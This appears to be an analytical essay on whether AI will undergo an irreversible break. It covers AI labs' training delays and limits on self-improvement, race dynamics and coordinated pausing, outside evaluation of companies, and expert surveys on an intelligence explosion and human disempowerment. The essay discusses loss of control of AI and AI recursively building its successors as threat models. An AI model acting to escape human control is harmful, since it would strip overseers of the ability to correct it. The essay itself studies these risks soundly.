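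Anthropic's delay is better evidence of deliberate choice, because no incident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 people are moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior staff working on capabilities. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

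Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it looks small compared with the acceleration in AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If the company stopped all progress for six weeks in a year, it would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. It would have to stop for about 25 weeks to return to the old pace. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's acknowledgement that smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay and will make up for part of the lost time.

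The benefits of a pause can still outweigh the lost progress if people use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which he first called for a slower pace, Amodei argued that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Present models show plenty of such behaviour. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but six weeks is less than an eighth of a year.

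Commercial pressure has been visible, but weaker than the case for inevitability would suggest. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that they were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not immediately punish the delay, though one morning's trading proves little. The same article links another of Anthropic's new rules to investor pressure. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to help build future models, whereas Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

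### A speed limit on self-improvement

A waiting period of this kind sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. In Toby Ord's analysis, that minimum is enough to prevent unlimited growth by a fixed date. A wait of 14 days allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. If every round doubled capability, 26 rounds would multiply it by about 67 million and six rounds by 64.

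At present the shorter wait has little effect. If a training run takes three months, adding two weeks reduces the number of rounds from four a year to about three and a half. The rule would matter more if AI systems learned to produce successors in weeks or days, but that is also when Anthropic would profit most from breaking it. Amodei says the period may get longer, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next.

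In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to impose such a limit on everyone, along with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the overall pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* explains that the government could block unsafe models and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. He does not want a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Some people think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

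### Why rivals don't slow down together

Nobody has yet demonstrated a lasting slowdown that rival developers share and outsiders can check. In 2026 each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. Constantin notes that, one day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why AI companies don't slow down, which is that any company that did so alone would lose too much. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each get 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. Racing is then better whether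 the rival slows down (10 rather than 8) or races (4 rather than 2). But if a risk of disaster cuts the value of racing alone from 10 to 7, a company that trusts its rival to slow down does better by slowing down too.

If Altman and Amodei believe what they say about the danger, their companies are closer to the case where each would rather stop if it knew the others had stopped. The obstacle is then trust, and building trust is easier than changing what the companies want. Vinge's argument is also less conclusive in this case, because he assumed that each competitor would want to win even if it knew the others had stopped.

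Trusting AI companies requires inspecting them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the promised access. METR's November report on Anthropic, with most of its best evidence redacted from the public version, supports him at least in part. Mowshowitz also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to word them evasively.

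Rivals would also have to agree on what to measure. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could relax these limits as safety methods improved. Webtekno reports that OpenAI favours measuring how well a model predicts text, but that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the results are hard to compare between companies and miss some of the gains from letting a model reason at length. Altman and Brockman also do not propose anyone to enforce the limits.

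*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had earlier proposed a simpler scheme. Whenever a model failed an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. This would replace a general judgement about pace with a definite trigger. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

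### Washington and Beijing

Governments can stop AI products. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune. These measures controlled who could use finished models, but they did not limit training or stop the companies from using the same systems for their own research. Such restrictions would not prevent AI from speeding up its own development inside a laboratory. Elon Musk's response to Amodei's September essay also focused on public access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

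President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomes it as a step towards placing evaluators in every company. The accord is voluntary, and a company could comply fully without slowing down.

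The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wants the two countries to go further and coordinate on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep advanced chips away from China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* stresses his condition that a slowdown must not let China take the lead. China's *Global Times* called his September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a pace set by the leader unless it is more afraid of the technology than of losing.

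Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Six weeks later they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but they did not limit the number of their missiles until 1972.

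## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

How much restraint is justified depends partly on how likely a break is. Nobody seems to have asked that in a large survey of AI researchers or forecasters. Respondents have instead estimated when machines will match people, whether AI research will speed itself up, and how likely extinction is. Each estimate covers only part of the chain of events that a break would involve.

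### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs human intervention.

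Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they did not necessarily expect an explosion. Sixteen of the 25 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of compute or data, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is close to the second condition for a break.

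Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen people, drawn from both sides, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them thought coming up with the ideas would be harder to automate.

Field and colleagues' interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the counts, which are rough. The researchers invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts or recommendations. One author identified the themes alone. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. The abstract gives 17 of 25, but the results section gives half of the 20 who clearly addressed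 the question.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has questioned far more people, though more briefly. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of 15 per cent. Each person saw only some of the questions.

About 300 of them judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those respondents, 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about even odds, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely to be correct. Someone could accept the argument and still think AI will never do nearly all research and development, so these figures don't measure how likely they think an explosion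 is.

AI Impacts asked some respondents to assume that unaided machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession was 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

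The survey questions closest to an irreversible break are about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent when the question mentioned AI advances in general, and 10 per cent when it mentioned only people's inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is just one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to come from loss of control than from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the median.

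AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. The median answer to the general version of the question rose to 10 per cent. Across all versions, about half of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

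The dates also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not bother to open such a survey. AI Impacts checked a related possibility for 2023 and found that highly cited researchers were less likely to reply, but those who did were about as pessimistic as other respondents. That is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show what the 85 per cent who didn't reply think. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it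 draws from.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

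The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Once the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century is included, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), not the even chance people often quote. By the same method, the chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent.

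A forecast of what a panel will agree on is also different from a forecast of what will happen. In 2025 the institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the probability of the scenario. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

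The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In the 2026 round, the institute also asked how much AI would matter by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be a technology of the century, like electricity, and a 24 per cent chance that it would be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. They gave 11 per cent to the top level, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans. This question comes close to asking about a break with human-centred development, but the scale measures only the size of a change, not who directs it.

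### Why a date for AGI is not the probability of a break

A survey about when AGI will arrive does not show how likely respondents think an irreversible break is. Two people might both expect AGI in 2035, but one thinks firms will rent it out under ordinary laws and puts the chance of such a break at 1 per cent, while the other expects governments to lose control of it and puts the chance at 60 per cent.

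| What respondents estimated | Typical answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 | Whether people can keep up, and who directs events |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within two years of machines that outdo people at every task (AI Impacts, 2023) | 20% | Whether people could still steer or stop it |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (AI Impacts, 2024) | 10% | A comfortable loss of control, or permanent rule by a few people |
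| Effects by 2040 comparable to the rise of humans (Forecasting Research Institute) | 11% | Who directs events, and whether the change is permanent |

The 10 per cent figure is the only one here that covers both losing control and being unable to regain it. It is still a poor estimate of the chance of a break, because it includes extinction and probably excludes Vinge's happiest ending.

Other surveys are less directly about an irreversible break. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and countries recover from hurricanes that cost as much. Economists and forecasters gave mild answers when asked about growth.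 Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* (2026) notes that even when they assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, every group except the AI experts expected the American economy to grow by no more than 4 per cent a year.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. It also reports that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI.

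### Why the AI Futures Project expects it sooner

The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, have given much earlier dates than the panel and have changed them often. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion. His median had already moved to 2028, and other team members' medians were later. The most likely year can come well before the median if the later possibilities are spread over decades.

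In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gives the resulting dates as the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. By November 2026, the project had moved its forecast earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a project update whose title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "After All".

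Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The AI Futures Project counts coding as automated once the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. That covers one occupation at one company, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every office job, sets a limit on cost and requires a product that customers can buy. If a company automated its own research in 2027 and kept the system to itself, as many of the researchers in Field's interviews expected, the panel could correctly answer that AGI did not yet exist.

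When AGI is defined more loosely, some researchers say it already exists. In October 2026, 22 per cent of the 103 researchers polled by the publication Cybernews said so, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll required only that AGI perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Because the sample was small, the difference from the panel's answer matters more than the percentage.

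Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI, yet in January the AI Futures Project expected it to arrive 16 years before the panel's median date for AGI. The rest of the gap comes mainly from different assumptions, above all about how much automated coding would speed up AI research. A smaller part may come from timing, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

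Forecasts that assume compounding growth also depend heavily on the growth rate. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon after perhaps five more doublings. Counting from August 2025, five doublings would take until April 2027 if each took four months, or until July 2028 if each took seven months, the doubling time METR had measured earlier.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks shorter timelines are justified but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been telling them for months. That is a fair question, but it is usually sensible to wait for outside confirmation of a company's claims.

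Other predictions are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. They set it beside an August 2025 pilot survey in which participants gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. METR (2025) ran that survey with just eight experts and ten superforecasters. The two estimates are compatible, because a system might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

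### How earlier forecasts fared

Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. By then AI could write fluent essays and pass professional exams, but hardly anyone thought it was superhuman in general, so he was too early. His wider window, from 2005 to 2030, has about four years left.

Specialists have made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another, according to a post that Hadshar co-wrote. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI systems performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Events given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen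 about once in 43 times, so one such surprise is weak evidence, but there have been others. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. If OpenAI's claimed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, holds up, this happened about a year after the forecast.

The panel's 2026 forecasts soon seemed to underestimate the pace of progress as well. The median forecast for the longest task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

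The dates in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2061, and respondents in late 2024 expected this by 2042. If forecasts keep moving the same way as new evidence arrives, the early ones were probably too cautious. But most of the shift happened between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, so it may reflect one large surprise.

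Company leaders have tended to overestimate how fast AI will advance. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. AI did not reach that level, unless intelligence is defined as performance on tests. Dario Amodei predicted AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", a deadline that is still a year away.

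These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that AI passes a particular test sooner than experts expect, and that less changes when it does than enthusiasts expect. The first three conditions for a break depend on both how soon AI passes such tests and how much changes as a result.

### Is the belief a faith?

Some critics think that forecasts miss the point because belief in a singularity is religious. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the hope of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. In the 2012 volume Amnon Eden co-edited, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the promise of immortality in software with the promise of heaven, and suggested that both appeal to the fear of death.

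Proudfoot's comparison fits Kurzweil much better than it fits gradual disempowerment, which includes no promise of eternal life. She also accepted that the comparison would not show that the singularity hypothesis is false.

In the same volume, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made a more careful charge, that believers in the singularity were relying on faith. They compared the singularity with miracles because it would be enormously important, nobody has seen it, and it is distant in time. They argued that a rational person should believe in such an event only if there is a proof or good observations to support it. They found neither, but they did not conclude that the singularity would never come.

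Vinge replied that pure proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. This seems right, since governments prepare for wars that nobody can prove will happen. But his argument only supports treating a singularity as possible, so Bringsjord's criticism still applies to anyone who calls it inevitable.

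The evidence has also changed since 2012. Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed testing for real progress by asking a machine to write a program from a mathematical description of what the program should do. AI systems now do this routinely, which is some evidence for the first condition of a break but no evidence for the last.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They think this pursuit harms people now, concentrates power, and produces systems that have no defined purpose and that nobody can properly test for safety.

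Their point about testing is good and doesn't depend on the history. The history can't show whether AI could displace people, but it may help explain why rich donors and founders have paid to build it. If an ideology leads people to build AGI, it makes a break more likely, whatever one thinks of the ideology.

Eden objected in his 2016 report that opponents often dismiss the singularity without an argument. Calling it science fiction or a religion doesn't identify a false premise, and submarines were once science fiction too. Thorstad, by contrast, does give an argument, saying which premise he rejects and providing figures.

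### Motives and testimony

A believer's motives don't make a claim true or false. A valid proof from a man who longs to live forever is still valid, and a chip company's criticism of doomsday scenarios isn't wrong just because the company wants to sell chips. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's new model can do a researcher's job. The company would announce success nine times in ten if the model could do the job. Because investors like good news, it would also announce success six times in ten if the model couldn't. An announcement of success should then raise the outsider's estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent. If an independent tester was just as good at recognising success but wrongly reported it only one time in ten, the tester's report of success should raise the estimate from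 50 to 90 per cent.

Sceptics among Field's interviewees pointed out that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. Companies may also play down dangers when they face lawsuits, or stress them when strict rules would burden smaller rivals. The executives who declared a singularity in 2026 were describing products they sell. Their statements deserve more weight when they come with a sacrifice by the company, as when Anthropic postponed a training run.

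Critics have interests too. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought those academics might lose funding. These pressures would make academic scepticism look more widespread than it is. Nvidia, whose chief executive dismisses talk of the singularity, would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down. A commentator who has predicted failure for years will find it embarrassing to change his mind. Organisations that study AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened.

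Selection can bias a group's overall opinion even if everyone in it is sincere. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a company that is trying to build such AI, so agreement among its employees is partly a result of who applied. The more than twenty signatories of the paper by Chan and colleagues are distinguished, but they are not a random sample either.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Giving up a job like that is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, though he may have seen things that outsiders have not.

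When a prediction has a date, people can check it later and have less need to guess at the forecaster's motives. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that the company might completely fail to reach it. Outsiders will be able to check the result in 2028 if OpenAI lets them test the system.
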